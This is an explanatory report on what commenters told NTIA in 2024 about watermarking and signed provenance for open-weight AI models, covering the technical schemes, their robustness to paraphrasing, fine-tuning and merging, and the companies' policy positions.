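# What commenters told NTIA about watermarking and provenance for open-weight AI models

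## What NTIA asked and what its report said about marking AI content

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is the agency in the US Department of Commerce that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. In February 2024 it asked the public about AI models that anyone can download, and it received 332 comments. It published the resulting report to the President, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, that July. The consultation dealt mainly with weapons, cyberattacks, competition and research, but some commenters also discussed the narrower question of whether text, pictures and sound made with such models can still carry a mark that shows where they came from.

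An AI model turns an input, such as a written request, into an output using its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which takes requests from other software. Alternatively, it can publish the weights. An open-weight model, which NTIA calls an "open foundation model", is one whose weights the public can download, run and alter. One common way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data to change its weights.

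Content provenance is information about where content came from and how people have changed it. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself, statistical in text or visual in an image, that a detector can find. Signed metadata is a record of origin attached to the file, with a cryptographic signature that exposes tampering. The best-known format is C2PA, a standard from an industry coalition. Open weights complicate both methods because people who run a model on their own computers also choose the software around it, and that software often adds the mark.

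### The order and the request for comment

President Biden set the subject of NTIA's inquiry in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which he signed on October 30 of that year. In section 4.6, he told the Secretary of Commerce to work through NTIA, confer with the State Department, and consult companies, academics, civil society and others about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The Secretary then had to report to the President on the benefits and risks of these models and recommend policy.

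The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model mattered a good deal for marking. The model must have broad training data, many possible uses, and at least "tens of billions of parameters". The parameters are, in effect, the weights, and their number is the usual measure of a model's size. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety.

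Section 4.5 of Biden's order dealt separately with synthetic content. It told the Secretary of Commerce to report on ways to authenticate content and track its provenance, to label synthetic content, for example with watermarks, and to detect it. Another Commerce agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published that report, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4), in November 2024, four months after NTIA finished its own. NTIA may have left marking alone because NIST was covering it, but NTIA did not give that reason in its request for comments or its report.

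NTIA published its request for comment in the Federal Register (2024) on February 26, 2024, with replies due by March 27. The request contained nine numbered questions, seven of which had lettered sub-questions, 39 in total. NTIA did not mention watermarks, provenance or content labels in any of them.

In the background to its questions, NTIA named harms that people usually have in mind when they propose marking AI content. It warned that the lack of monitoring of open models might make it easier to create synthetic intimate images of people without their consent, or to run mass disinformation campaigns. It also defined generative AI to include models that produce images, audio and video, and listed the image generator Midjourney among its examples. Its questions about these harms were general, covering how severe they are, how they compare with the harms of closed models, and what safeguards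 exist.

Commenters therefore had to raise watermarking and provenance themselves. NTIA said its list of questions was not exhaustive and invited input on relevant ones it had not asked. Question 9 was a catch-all for other issues and "adjacent technological advancements". Commenters could also discuss the subject in their answers to several of the specific questions.

| Question | What NTIA asked | Where marking could come in |
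|---|---|---|
| 1d | Do some forms of access, such as an API or local hosting, bring more risk or benefit than others? | A company that runs the model as a service can mark everything it sends out. A user with a local copy decides alone. |
| 5b, 5c | Are there effective safeguards for models whose weights are public, and what are the prospects for better ones? | A mark that survived release of the weights would be such a safeguard. |
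| 5d | Can anyone regain control of released weights or limit their use, at what cost, and how reliably? | A marking rule made after release does not change the copies people already have. |
| 7a | What security, legal or other measures can limit the end use of weights? | A license could forbid users to remove marks. |
| 7c | When should those who deploy AI disclose that they are using an open model? | Disclosure about the model could go together with disclosure about the content. |
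| 7e | What should hosting services such as Hugging Face and GitHub do, and should they host models that fail certain safety standards? | A host could decline to offer image generators that leave their output unmarked. |
| 8c | Should government look at models outside the order's definition? | Most open image generators were outside it. |

Question 7c, which seems closest to a question about labels, concerns disclosing the use of an open model rather than marking the model's output. A business could do either without the other. For example, it could tell customers that its chatbot runs on an open model and still send them unmarked text.

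Anyone who wrote to NTIA about watermarks did so unprompted or while answering a general question about safeguards. A company that didn't mention marking may have opposed it, favored it, or only answered the questions NTIA asked. A count of comments for and against would therefore be a poor guide to opinion, and the submissions are more useful for their arguments.

### What NTIA concluded in July 2024

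NTIA based its report largely on the comments, along with two public events and other outreach. Its main conclusion was that the evidence neither justified restricting the release of model weights at that time nor showed that restrictions would never be justified. NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks and build the capacity to act on them.

NTIA based this conclusion on marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond closed models and existing technology. To count, a risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technologies, including smaller AI models. It also had to come from future releases and go beyond what already released models make possible. NTIA acknowledged that such risks are hard to assess because most research covers models that are already out.

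NTIA's analysis barely covers marking AI content. The body of the report contains the word "watermarking" once, on page 17, in a list of topics that outsiders can study when they have a model's weights: "vulnerability detection and mitigation, watermarking failures, and interpretability". The endnote to that sentence cites six papers, one of them on the reliability of watermarks for language models. The only other mention is in endnote 198, which quotes the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, on research that open models make possible, including work on robust watermarks. The words "provenance" and "C2PA" do not appear in the report or its 286 endnotes.

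Both passages are about the benefits of openness. NTIA treated watermarks as something researchers can test and improve when weights are public. That is a fair point, because people who can run a model freely can attack its watermarks and publish what they find. The concern that the same freedom lets a user turn a watermark off does not appear.

This is odd, because the report contains the general argument for that concern. NTIA explained that developers who publish weights can no longer control or see what users do with the model. They cannot withdraw access or moderate use. If a platform such as Hugging Face takes a model down, people who already have it can share it by other means. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of control. Users can also remove safeguards by fine-tuning and then distribute the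 altered model. An endnote cites a case in which removing the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 cost less than $200 and preserved the model's performance.

NTIA did not apply this reasoning about safeguards to watermarks, and its evidence does not quite support doing so, though much of the reasoning sounds right for both. The $200 experiment removed a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. A watermark is a different mechanism, so finding out how easily it can be removed requires separate tests.

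NTIA came closest to the subject in its pages on political deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or videos of public figures. It wrote that without "detection, disclosure, or labeling of synthetic political content", malicious actors could use such material to sway elections or spread disinformation. It added that deepfakes are hard to remove once released, even after being debunked, and that they give people an excuse to disbelieve genuine recordings, an effect known as the "liar's dividend".

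The examples are weak evidence about open weights in particular. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a fake President Biden discouraged them from voting in the primary, but the voice came from a proprietary cloning model. Campaigners in India did use open models to make personalized videos for voters, but NTIA cited later accounts that the feared confusion did not occur and that the technology helped politicians talk to voters in the country's 22 official languages. NTIA judged that the open models then within its scope might not make deepfakes substantially worse, since closed models could already produce them, though the risk might grow. It did not address who would apply the missing labels or whether someone who controls the model could remove them.

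### The image generators fell outside the definition

The order's size threshold excluded most of the models for which marking matters most. NTIA used 10 billion parameters as its working threshold and found that no text-to-image model with public weights exceeded it. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the open image generator that NTIA discusses most in its account of abuse, has 860 million. Its developer, Stability AI, had announced a third generation of Stable Diffusion in sizes from 800 million to 8 billion parameters, all below the threshold. A number of open text models already exceeded it.

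NTIA acknowledged this problem as a limitation of the report. It said that parameter counts may not track performance, especially for models that make images or video, and that a personal computer is enough to produce a deepfake video. In its chapter on harms to society, NTIA therefore extrapolated from smaller models, even though its second condition for marginal risk excludes what smaller models can do equally well.

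From this extrapolation, NTIA drew one of the report's firmest findings, that open models increase the risk of sexual abuse imagery of children and intimate images made without consent, compared with both closed models and older technology. Open models make such images cheap to produce in large numbers. A user can fine-tune an existing model on a set of images to depict a particular person, then generate without limit, and the volume can overwhelm platform moderators and police. Closed models can produce such images too. The fake images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed generator.

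NTIA said that a ban on releasing the weights of dual-use foundation models would not affect the models behind this imagery, since they are far below the threshold. If Congress or an agency had based a watermarking requirement on the order's definition, it would also have missed the open image generators, while covering large text models. NTIA suggested that future definitions include other features, such as the type of content a model handles and the number of people who use it. A rule based on those features could cover an image generator of any size.

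The benefit of marks is also less obvious for this kind of abuse than for political deepfakes. A fake intimate image harms its victim even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, and NTIA noted that wholly AI-generated content can injure the people it targets. A mark might still help a platform find such images, or help an investigator separate them from photographs of real abuse.

### What the recommendations leave open

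The report advises the government to first collect evidence through audits, research and a set of risk indicators. The government should then evaluate that evidence against thresholds set in advance, and track how long open models take to match closed ones. If risks substantially outweigh benefits, it should restrict access to models or take other action.

NTIA did not recommend a duty to mark content at any of these steps. The transparency emphasized in the first step concerns how developers build and test models and how people later use them. The worked example at the end of the report, a template for deciding when to intervene, is about a person who uses AI to make a weapon.

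The third step leaves more room for marking AI content. NTIA argued that the best way to reduce a risk will often lie "downstream of the model weights", where content spreads and does harm. It suggested better content moderation on online platforms, improved filters against fraudulent email, and interfaces designed to highlight possible misinformation. A platform that reads watermarks or signed metadata and shows the result to its users would fit this description, as would the research into technical and non-technical mitigations that NTIA wanted the government to fund. NTIA also raised the possibility of the government requiring hosting platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites, but it had in mind models too dangerous to release and did not mention models whose output is unmarked.

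NTIA set out the pros and cons of three broad policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them, or accepting and promoting them. It did not do the same for marking AI content. Opponents of watermark mandates for open models therefore cannot fairly claim that NTIA considered and rejected the idea, and supporters can cite only a passing remark about unlabeled deepfakes.

### After the report

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to the US Code notes reproduced by CustomsMobile, a customs reference site. A further order, published in the Federal Register on January 31, 2025, directed the President's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. NTIA's report was advisory, so there was no rule on marking AI content to undo. The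 administration's later AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models and called for action against synthetic media in the legal system, according to *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings.

Binding rules on marking came from California and the European Union. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 applies to providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, and their contracts must require licensees to preserve the system's ability to do so. A 2025 amendment, Assembly Bill 853, moved the start of these duties to August 2, 2026. It also addressed the point NTIA had raised in question 7e. Starting January 1, 2027, a site that offers the weights or source code of generative systems for download may not knowingly offer a system that does not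 include the required disclosures in its output.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is broader because it also covers text. Providers of systems that generate synthetic content must mark the output in a machine-readable form, using methods that are effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible". The Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its duties, but not from this one. Because the duty falls on the provider of a system, a company that builds an image service on downloaded weights must mark its output even if the developer of the weights never did. In November 2025 the European Commission began work on a voluntary code of practice on how providers can comply.

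## How marks work and what happens to them when weights are public

The EU requires marks to be as robust as technically feasible. For open-weight models, how robust a mark can be depends largely on what produces it. The software that runs the model can add the mark, the weights can produce it, or a camera or program can attach a signed record to the finished file. NTIA stopped taking comments in March 2024, before researchers had done most of the tests on marks in the weights of text models, so it would be unfair to judge commenters by later results.

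### Watermarks added by the software that runs the model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the weights turn the text so far into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Separate software then converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. A generation-time watermark changes only what this software does, so whoever runs the model applies the watermark.

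*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that many later studies build on. Before each token, the software uses a key and the previous token to split the vocabulary pseudorandomly into a "green list", which holds a fixed share g of the vocabulary, and a "red list". It then adds a small constant to the score of every green token and picks the next token as usual.

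With a constant of 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise about 7.4-fold. If g is 0.25 and all continuations are equally likely, the chance of a green token rises from 25% to about 71%. If only one continuation makes sense, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the boost changes almost nothing. This protects quality but makes the mark weak in predictable text, such as simple code or a passage the model has memorized.

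A detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It repeats the split at each position and counts the green tokens. If G of the T tokens are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − gT) / √(T·g·(1 − g))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green token count in unmarked text. Suppose a text has 200 tokens and g is 0.25. Chance gives 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector counts 110, z is 60 / 6.1, or about 9.8. A text needs 75 green tokens to pass a threshold of 4, and about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would do so by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested watermarked 200-token texts from a small open model, OPT-1.3B, with half the vocabulary green. They detected 98.4% of them at that threshold.

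Someone who wants to hide the mark can rewrite the text. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), the watermarking paper NTIA cites in its endnote, tested this by having GPT-3.5, a specialized paraphrasing model and human volunteers rewrite marked text. The paper measured detection as the chance that a marked text ranks above an unmarked one, so guessing scores 0.5. After machine paraphrasing, the score stayed above 0.85 for texts of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts that began at about 600. The volunteers weakened the mark more, but the detector could still usually find it after about 800 tokens, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

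The watermark survives paraphrasing because a rewriter usually keeps some phrases from the original, which leaves slightly more green tokens than expected by chance. If 30% are green instead of 25%, the z-score reaches 4 at 1,200 tokens. Paraphrasing therefore mostly increases the amount of text a detector needs.

*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes a different kind of watermark, which ties the choice of tokens to a secret sequence of random numbers and leaves the model's overall probabilities unchanged. The researchers could detect it in as few as 35 tokens of text from two open models, even after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. At the same significance level, they detected only about a quarter of the responses from Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, whose answers are more predictable.

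All of these results assume that someone applied the mark. If a user runs a downloaded model with ordinary software, which does not add the boost, about 25% of the tokens are green, z stays near 0, and a longer sample does not help detection. The user needs no special skill and may not know a watermark was available. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed their first scheme for proprietary models, so this limit was clear more than a year before NTIA asked for comments.

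### Marks in the weights before March 2024

The alternative is a trained-in watermark. The developer applies it once, before release, by changing the weights so that ordinary software produces marked output.

In *The Stable Signature* (2023), Meta researchers Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues pointed out that the public release of Stable Diffusion added its watermark after generating the image, and that users could turn it off by changing one line of code. They moved the mark into the decoder, the part of the model that turns an internal representation into pixels. They first trained a separate network, the extractor, to read a 48-bit signature from an image, then fine-tuned the decoder until every image it produced carried the chosen signature. The fine-tuning took about a minute on one graphics processor and used fewer than 500 images.

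The detector runs the extractor and counts the matching bits. An unmarked image matches about 24 of the 48 bits by chance, and a threshold of 41 keeps false alarms below one in a million. With false alarms limited to one in a billion, Fernandez and colleagues detected 99% of unedited images, 84% of images cropped to a tenth of their area, and 65% of images that had been cropped, brightened and compressed. The marked model scored about as well as the original on a standard measure of image quality.

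Fernandez and colleagues also tried to remove the mark by fine-tuning the decoder again, and found it hard to weaken the signature much without visible artifacts. This is encouraging, but it was the designers' own test of one kind of retraining, so it does not settle how durable the mark is. They also found that a person who has the extractor can erase a signature or add one to a genuine photograph, so the developer has to keep the extractor private. The mark is also much easier to erase with the image model's original, unmarked encoder and decoder. They considered such access unlikely because a developer need not release the originals, but if the unmarked model is already public, anyone can get them.

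In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Gu, Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to imitate a copy of itself whose software watermarked its text. In one method, called distillation, the student learns to match the marked copy's probabilities for each next token. The student learned a strong green-list mark so well that detection was near-perfect on text it generated with ordinary software. It learned subtler marks less well, and the detection score fell to 0.80 when the green list depended on the previous two tokens instead of one.

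The strong mark reduced quality. Gu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to another model. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text. The student scored 17.6, compared with 11.8 for the unmarked model and 16.5 when software added the same mark. A milder mark with one fixed green list scored 12.9 and was still easy to detect.

Gu and colleagues then fine-tuned the marked models on ordinary web text, and the watermark disappeared. They left this problem to later work and suggested using such marks for finished chatbots, which users are less likely to train further. They also showed that people can copy a mark. They trained a less careful model on marked answers from Llama 2-Chat, and it gave harmful answers to 71% of a set of toxic questions, compared with 0% for Llama 2-Chat. Those harmful answers carried Llama 2-Chat's watermark, so they advised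 against using a watermark to blame a text on a particular model.

A well-read commenter in March 2024 could therefore know that downloaders can avoid marks added during generation, and that image and text models can both carry a mark in their weights, though a text model loses it under further training. The commenter could also reasonably hope that better training would prevent this loss.

### Later tests of trained-in text marks

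In October 2024, Christ, Gunn and colleagues at Columbia, Berkeley and Google published a mathematical argument for a more durable mark in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*. Their method uses the model's last layer to add a small random number to each token's score. The list of these numbers is the key. To test a text, the detector adds up the numbers for its distinct tokens. The sum tends to be near zero for ordinary text and grows with length for marked text.

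They call this mark "unremovable", meaning that nobody can remove it without ruining the model's quality. They prove that removing the mark requires a change to the model larger than the mark itself by a factor of nearly the square root of the vocabulary size. The proof assumes that the attacker has only a vague idea of the original weights, centered on the marked version, and changes only the numbers that hold the mark. In experiments with OPT models and texts of about 300 tokens, they detected at least 80% of marked texts at the stronger settings. The strongest attack they tried, adding more random noise, cut detection to 50% only when the quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100.

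Most people who alter open models do so for reasons other than removing a watermark. They compress a model to fit a smaller computer, fine-tune it for a task, or merge it with another by combining their weights. In February 2025, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues published the first systematic test of how these changes affect watermarks, *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*. They put several marks into Llama 2 7B, altered the model, and generated 100 texts of 200 tokens for each case. The table shows the percentage of texts detected at a false-positive rate of 5%, so a figure near 5 means the mark is no longer detectable. GaussMark, the third method, adds secret random noise to the model's existing weights.

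| Change to the marked model | Distilled green list | Christ and colleagues' method | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98 | 99 | 97 |
| Removal of half the weights | 100 | not tested | 97 |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50 | 93 | 68 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55 | 51 | 66 |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35 | 24 | 48 |
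| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22 | 23 | 29 |

Compression barely affected the marks, as expected, since it is meant to preserve the model's behavior. Fine-tuning on general web text destroyed most of their usefulness. A form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and makes only limited changes to the weights did less damage. Marks faded fastest in text on the subject of the new training, so a model fine-tuned on mathematics lost more of its mark in mathematical text than in news.

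These results weaken the practical case for calling Christ and colleagues' method unremovable. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, detection dropped from 98% to 23%, while perplexity improved slightly, from 7.5 to 7.0. This does not contradict the proof, which assumes the attacker leaves alone weights that fine-tuning changes. Gloaguen and colleagues also noted that the prominent open models lack the component that holds this mark. A developer would have to add it, and a user could easily find and disable it.

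Gloaguen and colleagues made a watermark somewhat more durable by training it into a small GPT-2 model with about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, they could still detect the watermark in 84% of texts, compared with 73% after the shorter training. They doubted that the gain was worth the expense for large models.

*OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has since improved on these figures. It trains the model and the detector's rule together, so that the detector looks for the pattern the model learned. It also trains the mark to withstand the kind of weight change that tends to erase it. After an equal merge with the unmarked model, it detected 57% of texts at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with at most 34% for earlier methods. After 300 steps of fine-tuning it detected 70%, compared with 48% for the best earlier methods. After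 1,500 steps it detected 37%, compared with 23%.

Merging is common, with more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (July 2026), Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues showed that a developer can prepare a watermark for merging. Their method simulates a merge with the unmarked model at every training step and adjusts the weights so that the merged version still carries the mark. With one common merging method, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points without reducing quality compared with ordinary distillation. Fine-tuning alone still cut detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the subject of the new training, and to between 28% and 40% on other subjects.

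Other work has reduced the loss of text quality. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) rewards a model for producing text that GaussMark's detector flags, while training it to stay close to good human writing or to a stronger model. At similar quality, the resulting mark is nearly as easy to detect as a strong generation-time mark.

The most recent method, *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, August 2026), has some of the best results so far. It builds a set of green lists into the model's last layer, and the meaning of the preceding text determines which list applies, so a paraphrase tends to use the same list as the original. The method detected at least 99.9% of unedited texts from Llama 2 7B, and the model showed no measurable loss on three standard tests of ability. After a machine paraphrase, it still detected 91%, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Compression had almost no effect.

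They also fine-tuned the marked model to follow instructions, as people often do to turn a base model into a chatbot. They detected the mark in every text when the model continued news articles, but in only 70% when it answered instructions, which is most of what a chatbot does. Longer fine-tuning on web text weakened every mark they tried, though their own held up best.

OpenStamp also requires more work from the developer. Its detector compares how likely a text is under the marked model and under the original, so it needs both sets of weights. The developer must keep the original weights secret, because anyone who had both sets could work out the mark. A social media platform could run a public green-list detector itself, but with OpenStamp it would have to send text to each developer's detection service. Bakshi and colleagues also say their method does not suit models whose original weights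 are already public. A developer therefore could not use it to add a secure mark to a model that people had downloaded before NTIA's consultation.

### Signed metadata

C2PA is the main standard for signed metadata. A camera, editing program or online service that uses it writes a record of how it made or changed a file. The record includes a hash, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. The signer then signs the record with a private key.

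Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so a detector needs no secret, only the file, the attached record and a list of signers to trust. If someone changes the picture, the hash no longer matches, and if they change the record, the signature fails. A forger without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for a new record, however good their AI model is. But a valid signature does not prove that the record is true, because a dishonest signer can sign a false statement and a thief can sign with a stolen key.

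A provenance record is much easier to lose than to forge. Many programs and websites discard metadata when they save or resize a file, and a screenshot contains none of the original's metadata. Copying and pasting text also removes it. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of anything, especially since most files, genuine or not, never had one.

A person who runs an image model at home can leave the images unsigned, just as they can skip a watermark added during generation. Training cannot prevent this, because the weights produce only the picture, and other software creates and signs the file.

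Signing genuine photographs avoids the problem because it requires no help from the people who build or run image generators. The camera signs each picture when it is taken, and a news agency that edits the picture can add its own signed record. A person with an open model can make a convincing fake of a news photograph but cannot give it the agency's signature. However, the method does not cover old photographs or those from cameras that do not sign, and a camera will sign a picture of a screen that shows a fake.

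All of this information was available to commenters in March 2024. Digital signatures date from the 1970s, and the C2PA coalition published the first version of its specification in January 2022.

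## What AI companies and open-source groups told NTIA

Five companies that build or host AI models told NTIA little about marking, and none claimed that a mark would survive after users altered a downloaded model. Stability AI's *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) discusses marking the most fully. Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) and the comments from Meta (2024) and Hugging Face (2024) each include a few sentences about it. OpenAI (2024) did not mention it.

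All five had a commercial interest in the outcome. OpenAI mainly sells access to closed models. Google sells access to its closed Gemini models and publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models. Meta gives away the weights of its Llama models and also runs Facebook and Instagram, which would have to decide how to handle marked and unmarked content. Stability AI publishes the weights of its Stable Diffusion image generators and sells services to businesses that use them. Hugging Face runs the most widely used site for sharing models.

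The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarizes 31 comments to NTIA, including those from IBM, Databricks, GitHub, the research group EleutherAI and several trade associations. None of the summaries mentions marking, but each is only a few sentences long, so the full comments may have discussed it.

### Marks added by services and software

Stability AI wrote on page 11 that it adds an invisible watermark and C2PA metadata to images customers make through its API. These measures cover only images the company generates on its own service.

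For people who download its models, Stability AI includes a watermarking module by default in its open code libraries, so that businesses can easily add the watermark to their own products. Stability AI links to the code, which shows that the module exists but not how many people leave it on. Fernandez and colleagues had pointed out that users could easily turn off a generation-time watermark like this one.

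The default still has some value, because a small firm that builds an image service with this code gets a watermark automatically and may have little reason to remove it. Stability AI wrote on page 2 that people had downloaded its models more than 150 million times and that Stable Diffusion accounted for up to 80% of AI-generated images. It did not say what share of those images came from its API or from unmodified copies of its code, which is the important figure for marking.

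In its answer about different forms of access (page 4), Hugging Face listed watermarks among the steps a company can take when it runs a model behind an API, along with monitoring users and limiting how many requests they make. It did not list them under local hosting, which it said gives the user full control and is harder to monitor. This fits what was known about generation-time watermarks, but Hugging Face did not say whether any mark could work on a user's own computer.

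OpenAI warned that a malicious user who has a model's weights can often remove "system-level safeguards", which would include a watermark added by software. However, OpenAI was discussing catastrophic risks, and its examples were cyberattacks and biological weapons. Google wrote on page 5 that third parties could remove "safety measures or content filters" from a model with public weights, but it did not mention watermarks there.

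### Marks inside the model

Google wrote on page 14 that researchers had found techniques to establish provenance that "could be embedded within open models". The passage is about learning how open models spread and what people use them for, rather than about trained-in watermarks. It cites one paper, *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, by Jiashu Xu and colleagues.

Unlike a watermark, which identifies a model's output, a fingerprint identifies the model itself. Developers train the model to give a particular answer to a secret prompt, and can later use that prompt to check whether someone else's model was copied or derived from theirs. The model's ordinary answers contain no mark, so a reader cannot use the fingerprint to find out whether an AI model wrote a suspicious article.

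Google's sentence is therefore not evidence that content from open models can carry a lasting mark. Google was also cautious about the techniques it did mean, saying there were many open questions about using them at scale. It asked governments to support research and a common approach among developers of open models.

Google used the word "provenance" in two other senses on page 16. The first concerned SLSA, a standard for recording how developers built a piece of software. Google wanted to extend it to AI models so that users could spot a model trained on bad data. The second concerned digital content. Google had joined the C2PA coalition the month before, and listed it among the forums it thought NTIA should encourage developers of open models to join. It did not explain how a person running an open model at home would use the C2PA standard. C2PA would be of limited use for Gemma because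 Gemma writes text.

Meta discussed watermarks on page 34, in response to NTIA's questions about safeguards. It named three of its research projects that might lead to safeguards, including *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. That paper is about whether watermarked text leaves traces in a model later trained on it. Such traces could show that a developer had trained a model on another model's output, but not whether a given text came from a downloaded copy of Llama.

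Meta added that the results "do not yet transfer to product use cases". This is the most direct statement about the limits of watermarking research in any of the five companies' comments, but it is hard to interpret. It applies to all three projects, including one about attacks on cryptography, and Meta did not say whether the obstacle was cost, quality or durability. Meta also did not mention *The Stable Signature*, its own researchers' work on trained-in image watermarks, which was much more relevant to NTIA's question about safeguards for public weights.

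Meta and Hugging Face also argued that open weights help people study watermarks. Meta wrote on page 27 that the 2022 release of its OPT language model had enabled advances in watermarking at the University of Maryland, citing testimony to Congress by Hugging Face's chief executive. Hugging Face cited the Maryland research itself, *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, on page 9.

The claim is correct, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested their watermark on an OPT model. NTIA made the same point in its report. But the Kirchenbauer watermark is added as the model generates text, so the example does not show that the resulting marks work on open models.

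### Who should have to mark content

Of the five companies, only Stability AI took a position on laws that require marks. On page 15 it warned that some proposed rules on watermarks, labels and disclosure risked being too broad, because they might cover researchers and developers who publish a model but have no part in the finished product or its features. It wanted marking requirements to distinguish between the developer of a model and the deployer, the business that offers it to users, and it praised a Senate bill by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar for attempting this.

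Stability AI reported that by February 2024, 1,417 outside developers had published 2,036 altered versions of SDXL, one of its image models, on Hugging Face (page 7). A duty on everyone who publishes weights would apply to all of these developers, whether or not they ran a service. Many would also have to find out whether their changes had damaged a watermark that someone else had added.

A duty that applies only to deployers leaves a serious gap. The original developer is the obvious party to train a watermark into a model, but would have no legal reason to try. People who run a model at home are their own deployers, so a rule limited to businesses would not cover them, and extending it to everyone would depend on people marking their own images.

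Stability AI's account of how to prevent misuse has the same gap. On pages 10 and 11, it described four lines of defense: the model, the deployer, the user and the platform where content spreads. Deployers would add watermarks, and platforms would check for them. Its measures for the model were filtering the training data, further training for safer behavior, and publishing known risks. If someone makes images at home with the watermark turned off, the remaining defenses are the laws against misuse and whatever the platform can detect. The company acknowledged that there were no "silver bullets", but called the combined measures "an effective defense" without providing data to support this.

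Other companies commented on responsibility in general. Microsoft (2024), which sells cloud access to AI models and publishes the weights of some of its own, described who bears the risk under each way of releasing a model. The Open Source Initiative summarized the position of Databricks, which sells data and AI services to businesses and released an open model, DBRX, that same month.

| Company | Who should be responsible | Where |
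|---|---|---|
| Google | Usually the business closest to the end use, because the original developer cannot verify what people do with an open model | Pages 2, 15 and 18 |
| Microsoft | Whoever uses downloaded weights; with a hosted model, the developer and the customer share responsibility | Page 6 |
| Meta | Model providers, later developers, deployers and users should each have distinct responsibilities, with a focus on end use | Pages 38 and 44 |
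| Databricks | Deployers, with a focus on consumer products and high-risk uses | Summary by the Open Source Initiative |

The four positions in the table all shift responsibility from the company that publishes the weights to those who use them, which benefits companies that publish weights. The shift also has a practical reason, since a developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers. That reason only partly applies to marking, because a developer can put a watermark into the weights before release without monitoring users. The positions are about AI risks in general, so it would be a mistake to count them as views on who should mark content.

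### Licenses

None of the five companies described a license term that requires marking, though a developer could include one. Meta wrote that people must accept its license and acceptable use policy before getting Llama 2, and that these prohibit intentionally deceiving or misleading others (page 10). Stability AI prohibits a range of unlawful or misleading uses of its most capable models (page 11), and Google prohibits harmful uses of Gemma (page 5). Hugging Face described license restrictions on use as a popular way to limit what people do with weights, along with gating, which requires people to request access before downloading a model (page 16).

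A license that bans deception differs from one that requires marks. A designer who uses an unmarked AI image as a poster background may mislead nobody, and would then break only the license that requires marks. Someone could also leave a watermark in place and still use the image to deceive people who never check for one.

Enforcing a marking term would be difficult. Google acknowledged that a prohibited use policy does little to stop bad actors from fine-tuning a model for malicious purposes (page 8), and that companies give up much of their control once they share a model (page 14). To act against someone who removed a watermark, the developer would also have to show that its model made the image, which is harder without the watermark. A marking term would probably work best with established businesses, which have lawyers and a reputation to protect.

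A license term that forbids people to remove a watermark could also keep a model from being called "open source". Google noted that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software does not allow restrictions on use (page 5). The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit whose sponsors include Microsoft, was then writing a definition for AI and told NTIA about that work in its own letter. According to Microsoft, the draft was based on the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system (page 9). A ban on removing watermarks would be hard to reconcile with that draft because it limits how people can modify the model. The weights could still be public, but developers who care about the definition would have a reason to avoid such a ban.

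### Hosting platforms and social networks

Google and Hugging Face gave NTIA different impressions of how much removing a model from a hosting platform limits its availability. Google wrote that removal would not prevent other platforms from sharing the same weights (p. 8). Hugging Face wrote that platforms can add warnings, restrict access or remove models that break their rules, "drastically reducing availability" (p. 6).

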